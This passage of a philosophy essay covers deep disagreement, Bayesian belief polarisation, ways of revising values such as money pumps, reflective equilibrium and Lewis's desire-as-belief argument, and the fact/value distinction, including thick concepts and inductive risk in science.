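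*Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* (Lugg, 1986) was an early criticism of Fogelin's pessimism. It touched on a reply that Feldman developed in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*. Suppose two people disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and two equally good encyclopedias give different answers. Both people should then suspend judgement, which ends their disagreement even though they still don't know who won. Feldman thinks deep disagreements work the same way. A person's total evidence supports a framework proposition, counts against it, or is neutral. If two people compare all their evidence and find no reason to prefer one framework to the other, both should stop believing that their own is correct.

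This works for the encyclopedias because both people accept that the sources are equally good. Neither the creationist nor the scientist thinks that the Bible and geology are equally good sources, so neither sees a tie that would call for suspending judgement. Feldman can answer that one of them is misjudging the evidence and that a rational resolution exists whether or not they take it. That may be true, but it is a claim about what they ought to conclude, and it gives neither of them a premise that the other will accept. Henderson (2020) makes the related point that another reading of Fogelin's argument is mainly about the role of common ground and deserves its own answer. Part of the trouble may lie in the original essay, where Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds two different models of deep disagreement.

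Feldman also accepts that people must act and governments must adopt policies, even where he thinks suspending judgement is the right attitude. Two legislators who both suspend judgement on a factual question still have to vote, and they may vote differently if they disagree about which mistake would be worse.

### Reasoning correctly and moving apart

Belief polarisation occurs when two people see the same evidence and each becomes surer of what they already thought. It can be irrational, as when people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that it can also follow from Bayes' rule, though many have treated it as a sign of irrationality. Suppose two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that White is winning. One believes that Smith is playing White and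 becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player. The other believes that Jones is playing White and becomes more confident that Jones is stronger.

If two people start with different credences in a claim but agree on how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, the evidence must move them in the same direction. They therefore cannot polarise, and they cannot converge by one becoming more confident and the other less. They can move in opposite directions when the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as who is playing White in a chess game.

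Jern and colleagues used this to reinterpret a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two made-up studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Afterwards the supporters believed more strongly in deterrence and the opponents less. A supporter might have a credence of 0.8 that the penalty deters, and also a credence of 0.8 that most experts believe it doesn't. If studies usually get the right answer when the expert consensus is right, but researchers' bias makes them equally likely to go either way when it is wrong, then two conflicting studies are evidence that the consensus is wrong. Because this supporter thinks the consensus is probably against deterrence, the studies count as evidence for it, and Bayes' rule raises the supporter's credence to about 0.88. An opponent with the opposite beliefs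 goes from 0.20 to about 0.12.

Nobody knows whether the participants reasoned this way. Jern and colleagues argued only that the results do not prove irrationality. To test their account, they ran an experiment with 417 people, who first saw a chart of how common four invented diseases were and judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. For one group, one test result named the most common disease in the likelier class, and the other named a rare disease in the other class. Dismissing the rare one as an error should have made these participants more confident in their first judgment. For a control group, the results named only the two classes and cancelled out.

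Some participants also had to say which test was more likely to be right. Among these, 43% of the first group became surer, compared with 22% of the controls. Among participants who were not asked this, the first group was still more likely than the controls to become surer, but its most common response (40%) was to become less sure. The results suggest that many people respond to contradictory evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that many others do not. *Rational Irrationality* applies the same kind of model to polarised beliefs about climate change.

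People can even move apart on two questions at once while agreeing about what the evidence shows. In an example of Danenberg's, two people want to know whether liberal or conservative policies would be best on the economy and on immigration, and we can suppose that they judge this by the same standard. One gives a probability of 3/8 to liberal policies being best on both, 1/8 to conservative policies being best on both, and 1/4 to each of the mixed combinations, so their credence that the liberal policy is best is 5/8 on each issue. The other person swaps the first two probabilities, so their credence is 3/8. Both then learn that the same side is right on both issues, which rules out the mixed combinations. The first person's credence on each issue rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. This gap can persist however much evidence of the same kind they see.

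A dispute can therefore be entirely factual and never be settled, and people whose opinions move further apart on the same evidence have not necessarily reasoned badly or disagreed about values. But this defence covers only polarisation that people could not have foreseen. Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization* that the standard Bayesian assumptions require a person's present opinion to match their best estimate of their future rational opinion. If Ruth expects an evening of reading to make her more confident that the factory is leaking, she should already be more confident. Dorst thinks that predictable polarisation can still be rational, but has to give up the standard assumptions to defend this view.

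## If no observation tests a value, how should values be revised?

Evidence often changes what people want, because much of what they want is instrumental. Suppose Anna's father is ill and could take a drug that would cause a week of nausea. She assigns his recovery a utility of 100 and the nausea a utility of −20. She thinks the drug would raise his chance of recovering from 20% to 60%, so its expected net benefit is 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20, and she wants him to take it. Then a large trial finds that only 30% of patients who take the drug recover. The expected net benefit falls to 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, and she now wants him to refuse it.

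The trial reversed Anna's preference about the drug without changing either utility. If she had valued his recovery at 250 instead of 100, she would still have favoured the drug, since 0.1 × 250 − 20 = 5. No trial of the drug could show her which figure was right.

Hume thought two mistakes could make a passion unreasonable, believing in an object that does not exist and choosing means that do not achieve the end. Anna had made the second. Once she had corrected it, he would have thought reason had no further grounds to criticise her, even if she preferred what she admitted was the lesser good for herself. Later philosophers have looked for ways to criticise a terminal value even when it does not rest on a false belief.

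### Preferences that run in a circle

One way is to show that a person's preferences conflict. In an example adapted from *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a coffee drinker likes sweet coffee but would rather eat less sugar. They can't taste the difference of one extra lump, so they prefer one lump to two, and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three.

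This person, holding the cup with one lump, would gladly swap it for the cup with three, then swap that for the cup with two. If someone then offered the original cup back for a small fee, they would pay, because they prefer one lump to two. They would end up with the cup they started with and less money. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, traces this "money pump" argument to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. Someone who foresees the whole series can refuse the first trade. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that foresight defeats the standard version, but argues that other versions work against people who plan ahead.

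Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that at least one of the three preferences should change. The drinker could decide that health matters more than taste and prefer one lump to three, or reason that differences too small to taste add up and prefer three lumps to two. The argument also doesn't rule out values that are consistent but appalling. Someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a scratched finger can still rank every outcome without a cycle.

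Moral judgements can also shift with the way a question is put. *Moral Preference Reversals*, a set of six studies with 719 participants, compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People judged the direct killing to be worse when they rated the acts separately, but better when they judged the two side by side. Someone who gives both answers has a reason to reconsider them, but the reversal alone doesn't show which one to keep.

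### Testing principles against cases

Reflective equilibrium, a term the philosopher John Rawls introduced, is a procedure for settling such conflicts. A person starts with their most confident judgements about particular cases and looks for general principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they are less willing to keep, and check the change against everything else they believe, including their factual beliefs. They repeat this until everything fits together, and start again when a new case conflicts with the result.

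In a case philosophers often use, called Transplant, a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others who are dying. Most people think this would be wrong, yet most also agree that in matters of life and death one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". People who hold both views have to give up the principle, narrow it, or accept the killing.

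In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) studied how people respond to this conflict. In the first experiment, 195 online participants judged six short stories. For one group, the last story was Transplant, which the control group did not read. Everyone then rated their agreement with several statements, including the principle about saving the most lives. The researchers invited them back about six hours later to rate the principle again, and 67 returned. Among those 67, the people who had read Transplant agreed with the principle less than the controls did, by about 0.8 standard deviations at first and 0.6 after the delay.

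In a second experiment, some participants rated the principle only after the delay, so nobody had prompted them to connect it with the story. Those who had read Transplant still agreed with it less than the control group did. A randomly chosen control participant would rate the principle higher than a randomly chosen Transplant reader about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had made no difference.

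About two-thirds of the participants in both experiments never came back, though their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did. Six hours is also a short time. Nobody rated the principle before reading the stories, so the evidence is a difference between groups, not a record of individuals changing their minds. Horne and colleagues also mention that some people may have agreed to "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing an innocent person. The story may have shown those people what the principle implied without changing their values.

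On average, the participants resolved the conflict by weakening the principle. Generalists and particularists disagree about whether that is the right default. Generalists favour keeping the principle, while particularists favour keeping the judgement about the case. Lerner (2013) argues against generalism from research showing that people readily endorse false generalisations, such as "All ducks lay eggs", which is false because drakes do not. A moral principle that sounds obviously true may likewise describe only what is usually right, in which case an exception should not be surprising.

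Pointing out inconsistencies is less effective when people already have firm views on an issue. Miske, Schweitzer and Horne (2019), in *What information shapes and shifts people's attitudes about capital punishment?*, gave 405 people either research findings on the death penalty or arguments that the usual reasons for supporting it clash with other things people accept. One argument was that we do not normally let money decide whether someone lives. Agreement with three statements, rated on a seven-point scale before and after reading, fell by 0.68 points among those who read the research and by 0.25 among those who read about the inconsistencies. The research had its smallest advantage on questions about retribution, to which figures on cost and deterrence are mostly irrelevant.

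A semester of argument changes views somewhat more. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, followed 137 Princeton students through an introductory course in moral philosophy and compared them with 62 students who did not take it. Over 12 controversies, including euthanasia and eating meat, the philosophy students' views moved about a quarter of a point further on a seven-point scale and were more likely to flip to the other side. Students who came to rely less on intuition tended to change their views most, while those who came to rely more on deliberation mainly grew more confident. The philosophy students had chosen the course, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the result, though the researchers found no systematic differences at the start.

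### What a better-informed person would want

A person's values can be consistent and still have been formed in ignorance. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant information and sees which of their desires survive. Suppose a man has hated dogs since one bit him as a child. Brandt would call the aversion irrational if it would fade once the man had fully taken in how rarely dogs bite, and rational if it would survive, however odd it seemed to others.

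Peter Railton, another American philosopher, changed the question slightly in 1986. He proposed that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want you to want in your present position. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that dehydration is the cause and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

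Lonnie's craving is a mistake about means, which Hume already allowed for. The proposal goes further than Hume only when information would change what someone wants for its own sake, as it might for the man who hates dogs. Two fully informed people could still want different things, so the proposal does not guarantee agreement.

In 1995 Connie Rosati objected that no single person could be fully informed in the way these accounts require. To choose between lives, you would need to know what each is like for the person living it. A woman deciding whether to become a nun would need a nun's faith to appreciate a life of prayer as a nun does, and would need to lack that faith to appreciate a secular life as a contented atheist does. Even if she somehow acquired every perspective, she might have changed so much that it is hard to see why her wishes should count as advice to the woman she used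 to be.

People can use a smaller version of the test by trying something before deciding how much they value it. Someone may dream for years of living alone in the country and find after one winter that they miss other people. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell account for such cases by proposing that people have beliefs about their own values, which can be wrong, and correct them using felt reward, such as pleasure or disgust, as evidence.

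Their example is a person eating escamoles for the first time. The person enjoys the taste and raises their estimate of how much they value the dish. Then they learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted, and lower the estimate. Someone tells them that the dish is very healthy, and because they already value health, they raise the estimate without feeling any new pleasure. Later they reflect that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. This aversion would produce disgust whether or not the disgust reflected anything they cared about, so they partly discount the disgust. Statisticians call this "explaining away": once one cause accounts for a piece of evidence, the evidence supports other possible causes less.

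This is a good description of how people find out what they like, and it explains why experience can overturn a confident opinion about one's own tastes. The title is too strong, though. "I value escamoles" is a factual belief about a person's mind, and learning that it is true does not show that escamoles are worth valuing. Two people could each correctly discover what they value and find that they disagree more than they had thought. Wentworth and Lorell also need to explain why some reactions are part of someone's "actual values" when an aversion to insects is not. They locate values in some high-level structure of the mind, distinct from what people say, choose or enjoy, but without a way to identify that structure, it is hard to check which reactions a person should discount.

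### Doubts about where a value came from

Disgust is not the only moral response that can be questioned because of its cause. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that some kinds of violence were more common among white people in the American South than in the North. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they attributed this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses even to small insults. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, who could deter cattle theft by having a reputation for violent retaliation. A man who believes that an insult calls for a fight might learn this history, realize that he has no cattle to protect, and begin to question his belief.

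Philosophers call this a debunking argument. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* explains that such an argument aims to show that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false, so the right response is to withhold judgement. Someone who discovers that racial bias has shaped their view of who deserves help has lost a reason to trust that view and needs to reconsider the question, but has not learned who does deserve help.

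Every value has a history, including tolerance and kindness, so having one can't by itself discredit a value. If there are moral truths, a value's history counts against it when that history would have produced the same view whether or not the view was true. If there are none, the history seems to matter only when the person has another value that condemns it, such as not wanting prejudice to decide how they treat people. The man who owns no cattle may know where his sense of honour came from and still be glad to have inherited it.

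### Why not treat values as beliefs about what is good?

People withhold judgement about what to believe. If valuing something were simply believing that it is good, people could perhaps revise their values by Bayes' rule, as Ruth and Peter revised their credences about the factory.

In the town with the flood barrier, D counts a loss twice when it falls on a household that can't rebuild, and C counts it once. To update their credence that D is right, the residents would need an observation whose probability depends on whether such losses matter twice as much. But C and D expect the same floods, the same damage and the same hardship afterwards, so every observation about the river has a likelihood ratio of 1 between their views.

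The philosopher David Lewis found a further problem, which arises even if people somehow do acquire evidence about what is good. *Desire as belief* (Lewis, 1999; first published in 1988) begins with a department choosing between two candidates for a job. Neiss is your affable old friend. Meane is the opposite, but a little better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that the appointment would be good. A belief seems to have moved you against all your desires. Lewis replied that desires can be cold as well as warm, and that a cold desire to hire the best candidate moved you. Hume had similarly remarked that people easily mistake "calm" passions for reason because these passions cause so little commotion.

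Lewis then examined the simplest version of the opposing view, that a rational person wants something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. The argument is easiest to follow in a later and shorter form:

1. **Desire as belief.** On a scale from 0 to 1, the value you give to Meane's appointment equals your credence that the appointment would be good.
2. **Invariance.** Learning that Meane has got the job does not change how much you value the appointment.
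3. Desire as belief must still hold after you learn the news. So the value you then give to the appointment equals your credence that it is good, given that it happened. By Invariance, that must equal your credence before the news.
4. Your credence that the appointment would be good must therefore be independent of whether it happens. Ordinary learning can destroy this independence.

Suppose you start with a credence of 0.5 that Meane will get the job and 0.5 that the appointment would be good, and treat these as independent, so that each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4. Then a colleague whom you trust completely tells you that if the department turns Meane down, it will have missed a good appointment. This rules out the combination in which Meane is turned down and the appointment would not have been good. By Bayes' rule, the other three combinations now each have a probability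 of 1/3.

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get it, but it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane does not get it, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Your credence that the appointment would be good is now 2/3, but if you learned that Meane had got the job, it would be 1/2. Under desire as belief, these are the values you give the appointment before and after the news, but Invariance requires them to be equal. Lewis kept Bayes' rule and Invariance and rejected desire as belief.

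Some critics kept the link between desire and goodness but changed its form. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, holds that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. Suppose you are certain that a walk would be slightly good, worth 1, and think that a concert is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. Desire as belief implies that you should prefer the walk, because your credence that it would be good is 1, against 0.5 for the concert. But the concert's expected goodness is 5, against 1 for the walk, so on Broome's view you should prefer the concert.

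Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, object that Invariance conflicts with the decision theory Lewis was using, which measures how welcome a piece of news would be. News that you have won a prize is welcome only if you don't already know it, so on this measure, how much you desire something has to change as you become sure of it. Stefánsson and Bradley still reject, without using Invariance, every version of desire as belief that has only two levels of goodness. Versions with many levels remain possible, as long as the content of claims about value can shift.

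Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, also use that kind of shift. If what counts as "good" depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, the claim that Meane's appointment would be good may not be the same claim before and after the colleague's remark, and Lewis's two numbers need not conflict. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, argues instead that, if desire as belief is true, your credence that the appointment would be good is your credence that something good happens, conditional on Meane's appointment. Learning that Meane was appointed could then never change it, so the table misdescribes what you believe.

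The most useful reply on how to revise values is *Desire-as-belief revisited* (2009). In it, Bradley and List separate factual claims from claims about value and suppose that a person treats the two as independent. Learning a purely factual claim then leaves every credence about value unchanged, and desire as belief no longer conflicts with Invariance. The colleague's remark caused trouble because it joined a fact about hiring to a claim about value. If someone thinks facts and values are correlated, Bradley and List see no reason to insist on Invariance, because learning the facts should sometimes change what that person thinks is good.

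So Lewis did not show that values can't be beliefs about goodness. But the reply that saves this idea gives little help in settling values by observation. People can learn about value from a purely factual discovery only if they already accept a connection between facts and values, for example that whatever most people dread is bad. Someone who doesn't accept that connection can learn the same fact without changing their values, just as the company's representative could accept the price figures and deny that wages ought to keep pace with them.

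### Whether there is a right answer to find

Moral realists can propose intuitions as the missing evidence. If there are moral facts, and if people's intuitions about cases tend to reflect them, then the widespread feeling that the surgeon must not kill the patient is more probable if the killing is wrong than if it is not, so its likelihood ratio is greater than 1. Reflective equilibrium then looks more like scientists giving up a theory because observations conflict with it than like people making their own opinions consistent.

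But how far an intuition should move anyone depends on how reliable it is, and the realist is in Peter's position with the inspector, except that Peter could test the river. People can check moral intuitions against the moral facts only by using other intuitions. Realists can answer that people also check their eyesight largely by looking again, and that some intuitions can be ruled out without knowing the moral truth. For example, an intuition that reverses when two options appear side by side resembles a temperature reading that depends on how you hold the thermometer.

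Realists also need to explain why moral disagreements last so long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several of their explanations. Some disagreements are only apparent. For example, two societies may judge polygamy differently because their circumstances differ, even though they share the same basic principles. Others come from disagreements about facts. People also resist moral views that would condemn what they want to do, which is less of a problem in physics. Derek Parfit added that secular moral reasoning is young and that it is too early to give up on agreement.

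Their opponents look for disagreements that would survive all of this. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich tentatively proposed the Southern culture of honour as one, since it does not seem to come from ignorance of any fact. A realist can reply that neither Southerners nor Northerners in the studies had put their views through anything like reflective equilibrium. That reply is hard to assess, because descriptions of the method are too vague to show when someone has applied it properly.

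Stevenson, who thought that some ethical disputes have no rational resolution, used "persuasion" to mean the ways people can still change each other's attitudes without offering facts, such as repetition, metaphor and tone of voice. He defined a "reason" as any factual statement that the speaker thinks likely to change an attitude. Brandt objected that a man might turn against socialised medicine for fear that his club would expel him, and that no one would call this a relevant reason. Stevenson agreed that most people would not, but said that in calling it irrelevant they were making a moral judgement about how the man ought to form his views. On this account, how values should be revised is itself partly a question of value, and two people who disagree about abortion might also disagree about which considerations ought to count.

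The American philosopher Brand Blanshard warned that it would be "an international disaster" if people generally accepted such a view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stevenson answered that believing in objective moral truths would not stop dictators from reshaping moral codes, and that people who cherish altruism have to fight for it with clear reasons as well as words like "right" and "wrong".

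Realists and their opponents would treat most actual arguments the same way, by correcting the facts, looking for inconsistencies and asking where a conviction came from. They differ over two people who have done all this without error and still disagree. A realist holds that at least one of them is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which, while Stevenson held that neither has to be. No one has ever been fully informed, consistent and free from bias, so no one has observed such a pair, and the dispute has gone on without a decisive case.

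## Can facts and values always be separated?

Realists and their opponents both imagine two people who agree on every fact and still disagree about values. Finding such a pair would require separating facts from values, which many ordinary words make difficult. Scientists may also need value judgements to establish facts. Decision theorists have shown that even a complete record of a person's choices would not be enough to identify the beliefs and values behind them.

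### Words that describe and judge at once

Calling an act "wrong" evaluates it but tells you almost nothing about what happened. Words like "cruel", "brave" and "rude" express what philosophers call thick concepts, because people use them to describe and evaluate at once.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam's main example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) was the word "cruel". A parent who hears that a child's teacher is cruel learns something about how the teacher behaves and also hears a criticism of him, without anyone needing to add that he is a bad teacher. Yet a historian can also write that a king was exceptionally cruel, or that his regime's cruelties provoked rebellions, and other historians can use evidence to dispute either claim.

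The usual reply is that the word "cruel" can be split into a factual description and a value judgment. "He is cruel" would then mean that he causes great suffering, which observation can test, and that doing so is wrong, which is a value judgment. Putnam answered that this description doesn't match how people use the word. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain, but most of them were not cruel. And someone who deliberately leads a gifted young person astray, to stop them developing their talent, may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Changing the description to "causes suffering without a good enough reason" would exclude the surgeons, but deciding whether a reason is good enough requires a value judgment.

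Putnam was probably right that no neutral phrase means the same as "cruel", but people who disagree about whether a particular teacher was cruel can separate facts from values without one. Suppose the teacher made a boy stand outside in the cold for an hour. Two parents can agree about the hour, the temperature, the boy's distress and the teacher's wish to humiliate him, and still disagree about whether this was cruel. If so, they probably differ over what discipline can justify. Reaching that point takes longer than this example suggests, because one parent may care about a fact that the other never thought to mention, such as whether the boy's friends were watching.

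#### Replacing the word with a measurement

Researchers often try to avoid the problem by defining a thick word precisely. In *Fact and Value*, the philosopher John Dupré gives the example "Sam is a violent little boy". Most parents would hear this as a criticism of Sam, and perhaps of themselves. A psychologist could instead define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour, and report that Sam is violent without criticising anyone.

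Dupré argues that a city's violence score gives nobody a reason to act until they know whether it is high or low, and whether that is good or bad. He adds that precise criteria have a point only because people want to evaluate things, since nobody would set a standard for class 1 potatoes if all potatoes were equally good. He concludes that no one can draw a sharp line between fact and value in the matters people care about, and that much of physics may be an exception only because the charge of an electron doesn't matter to us.

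Choosing a measure is different from applying it. A psychologist's decision to count a child's acts of aggression rather than, say, kind acts reflects a view about what matters. But once the psychologist has defined aggression, someone who thinks rough play is healthy should get the same count for that child as someone who hates it.

When a technical term is also an ordinary word, people may forget the definition and hear the ordinary meaning. Economists call a distribution of goods "Pareto optimal" if no transfer could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Dupré imagines one person who owns everything in the world and enjoys owning all of it. Giving a crust of bread to a starving child would spoil that enjoyment, so the distribution is Pareto optimal. Whether it meets the definition is a question of fact, but calling it "optimal" sounds like praise.

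Sometimes a change in values changes what people count. Dupré points out that, not long ago, people thought it was conceptually impossible for a man to rape his wife because they assumed she had no rights against him. The concept changed when people rejected that assumption, without any new discovery about what husbands did. Any count of rapes therefore relies on a moral view about consent. A survey can partly avoid this problem by asking women whether their husband ever forced them to have sex after they refused. Someone with the older view of marriage would have to accept the number who answered yes, even if they didn't call it rape.

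#### Poverty and well-being

Poverty statistics have the same problem. Suppose that a country's median income is 20,000, that 20% of people have less than 12,000, and that 8% have less than 8,000. Over ten years every income rises by half while prices stay the same. If the poverty line is fixed at 12,000, poverty falls from 20% to 8%, because only people who started below 8,000 are still under the line. If the line is 60% of the median, as in the European Union's measure of people at risk of poverty, it rises from 12,000 to 18,000, and the same 20% are below it.

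A minister can truthfully report that poverty has fallen by more than half while the opposition truthfully reports that it has not changed, because they define poverty differently. One defines it as lacking certain things, the other as falling too far behind other people. More data on incomes won't show which definition is right. Choosing between them is partly a judgement about what a decent life requires, but it may also depend on how much harm falling behind does, which is a factual question.

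In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claims" for hypotheses that state an empirical relationship, such as a cause or a correlation, but contain at least one term whose definition presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is an example. If long commutes made people's days less pleasant but left them just as satisfied with their lives, the claim would be true if well-being is defined as pleasant experience and false if it is defined as satisfaction with one's life.

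Researchers could replace a mixed claim about well-being, which combines facts and values, with a purely factual claim about scores on a particular questionnaire. Alexandrova objected that a science without mixed claims would no longer answer the questions that make people want a science of well-being. She proposed that researchers should instead find the value judgements in their measures, check whether they are controversial, and consult the people affected. It seems sensible to report the scores and also follow her proposal. People with different ideas of well-being can all accept the claim about scores, and the mixed claim explains why the scores matter.

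#### Dangerous climate change

In the 1992 United Nations climate convention, governments set the goal of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Scientists can estimate how far the sea would rise at a given level of warming and how many people would then live below the high-tide line. But to call that warming dangerous, someone also has to decide how much loss is too much, whose losses count, and how probable they have to be. The governments of a low island and a mountainous inland country could accept every estimate and still disagree about how much warming is dangerous.

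Fact and value are easier to separate in "dangerous" than in "cruel". Like the residents deciding about the flood barrier, the two governments can each state the chance and size of the harm they are willing to accept, and scientists can estimate whether a given amount of warming would exceed it. Fact and value are harder to separate in other parts of the climate debate, including the discount rate, which is a disputed mixture of both.

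### Does accepting a hypothesis take a value judgement?

A chemist can test the claim that a batch of medicine contains no lethal dose of a toxin, and the claim uses no obviously thick concept. Some philosophers still think a scientist can't accept even a claim like this without making a value judgement.

One version of the argument is that scientists prefer theories that are simple, accurate and consistent with what they already accept. Philosophers of science call these standards epistemic values, and Putnam argued that without them nobody could establish any facts. But they are values about what to believe, so the union and company representatives in the wage dispute could agree on all of them and still disagree about the raise.

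A more serious argument concerns ethical values. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner began by dismissing several easier ones. People value having science at all, scientists choose which problems to study, and they have ordinary human prejudices. None of this, he thought, shows that value judgements are part of scientific method itself. His own argument goes as follows:

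1. Scientists, acting as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, acting as scientists, make value judgements.

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. For example, Rudner said people would demand much stronger evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not demanded a higher one.

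#### An evidence threshold that moves

Suppose a factory has to ship or scrap a batch of its product. Shipping a sound batch costs nothing, and neither does scrapping a bad one, but each mistake has a cost. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the factory should ship the batch when its credence that the batch is sound is above this threshold:

threshold = cost of shipping a bad batch ÷ (cost of shipping a bad batch + cost of scrapping a sound one)

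The table is for a factory that starts with a credence of 0.5 that a batch is sound, and for independent tests that a sound batch is three times as likely to pass as a bad one.

| Batch | Cost of shipping a bad batch | Cost of scrapping a sound batch | Threshold | Tests it must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belt buckles | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Drug, during a shortage | 999 | 100 | 0.909 | 3 |
| Drug, with plenty in stock | 999 | 1 | 0.999 | 7 |

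A batch that has passed three tests has a probability of about 0.964 of being sound, whatever it contains. That is enough to ship the buckles, and enough to ship the drug if patients will suffer without it, but not if the hospital has plenty. The evidence is equally strong in all three cases, and the decisions differ only because the consequences of shipping a bad batch or holding back a sound one differ.

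Many institutions set different thresholds for this reason. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having to miss as few real ones as possible, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In *Science and Values in the Regulatory Process*, Ashford (1988) took the central question to be how much evidence should be enough to require regulatory action, which includes warning people about a risk, controlling it and compensating anyone it has harmed. The same evidence could justify a warning about a chemical but not a ban, because if the chemical turned out to be harmless, the warning would have done little harm, while the ban might have closed a factory.

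Scientists often use a conventional threshold instead. Many report an effect as significant at the 5% level, which means that if there were no effect, a result at least as extreme would turn up no more than one time in twenty. Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about this figure. (He also wrote that someone using the 5% level will be wrong once in every twenty times, but how often they are wrong also depends on how many of the hypotheses they test are true.) With a fixed threshold, scientists don't have to weigh how serious a mistake would be, but they apply the same standard to the buckles and the drug.

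#### Could scientists just report probabilities?

The factory's testers could report a probability of 0.964 and let the hospital decide what to do. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued for this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He rejected Rudner's first premise because he thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. People may use one hypothesis in many decisions, and a mistake has different consequences in each. The testers can't choose a threshold that suits both a hospital with plenty of the drug and one that has run out, but both hospitals can use the probability.

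Rudner had anticipated this reply. He answered that a scientist who determines that the probability is 0.964 has still accepted a hypothesis about that probability, and so has decided that the evidence for it is strong enough. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, also argues that reporting the uncertainty moves the value judgement to an earlier step without removing it.

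This answer is weaker than it looks. Someone can be 96.4% confident that the batch is sound without accepting a theory about their own confidence, just as someone can be thirsty without accepting a theory about thirst. So the regress need not start for someone who just has credences. The problem arises when scientists have to produce a number for other people to use, because that number depends on many earlier choices.

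Douglas's main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, completed in 1978. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses for two years, kept a fourth group as a control, and then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams re-examined the same slides and came to different conclusions about how much liver cancer the rats had. Douglas says that an industry-sponsored re-evaluation in the 1990s made dioxin look less potent and led to weaker water-quality standards in Maine.

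A pathologist might have 50 slides, of which 10 clearly show tumours, 20 clearly don't, and 20 are ambiguous. One who would much rather raise a false alarm than miss a cancer might report 30 tumours, while another who was more worried about needless regulation might report 10 from the same slides. Either total would look like raw data, but regulators who saw only that number could not replace the pathologist's priorities with their own.

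The pathologist could report all three figures, which would solve the problem for these slides, but a study involves many such choices, and nobody knows the error rate for some of them. Researchers who study the causes of disease, for example, often rely on death certificates, which are especially unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows quite how unreliable. Toxicologists also have to choose how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and they disagree about whether some carcinogens are harmless below a certain dose. Douglas adds that policymakers usually lack the expertise to interpret the data themselves. She thinks it would be a disaster, for instance, to have people who know far less than climatologists interpret the world's temperature records.

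#### Betz's defence of value-free science

The German philosopher Gregor Betz replied to arguments like these in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can hedge a risky claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, rather than assert it as it stands or say nothing. They can give a range, call something possible, or state what would follow if an assumption were true. The pathologist can report that between 10 and 30 of the slides show tumours. Someone still has to accept this claim, but Betz thought people can treat well-hedged claims like the many everyday facts that nobody seriously doubts.

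The factory example shows why this can work. If the pathologist's credence in the range is 0.99999, that is high enough to ship either the buckles or the drug. People who disagree greatly about how bad an error would be can all accept the claim, so their values don't affect whether they do. That credence might not be enough when the stakes are more extreme. Nobody would have wanted to test an atomic bomb with a one in 100,000 chance of setting off an unstoppable chain reaction.

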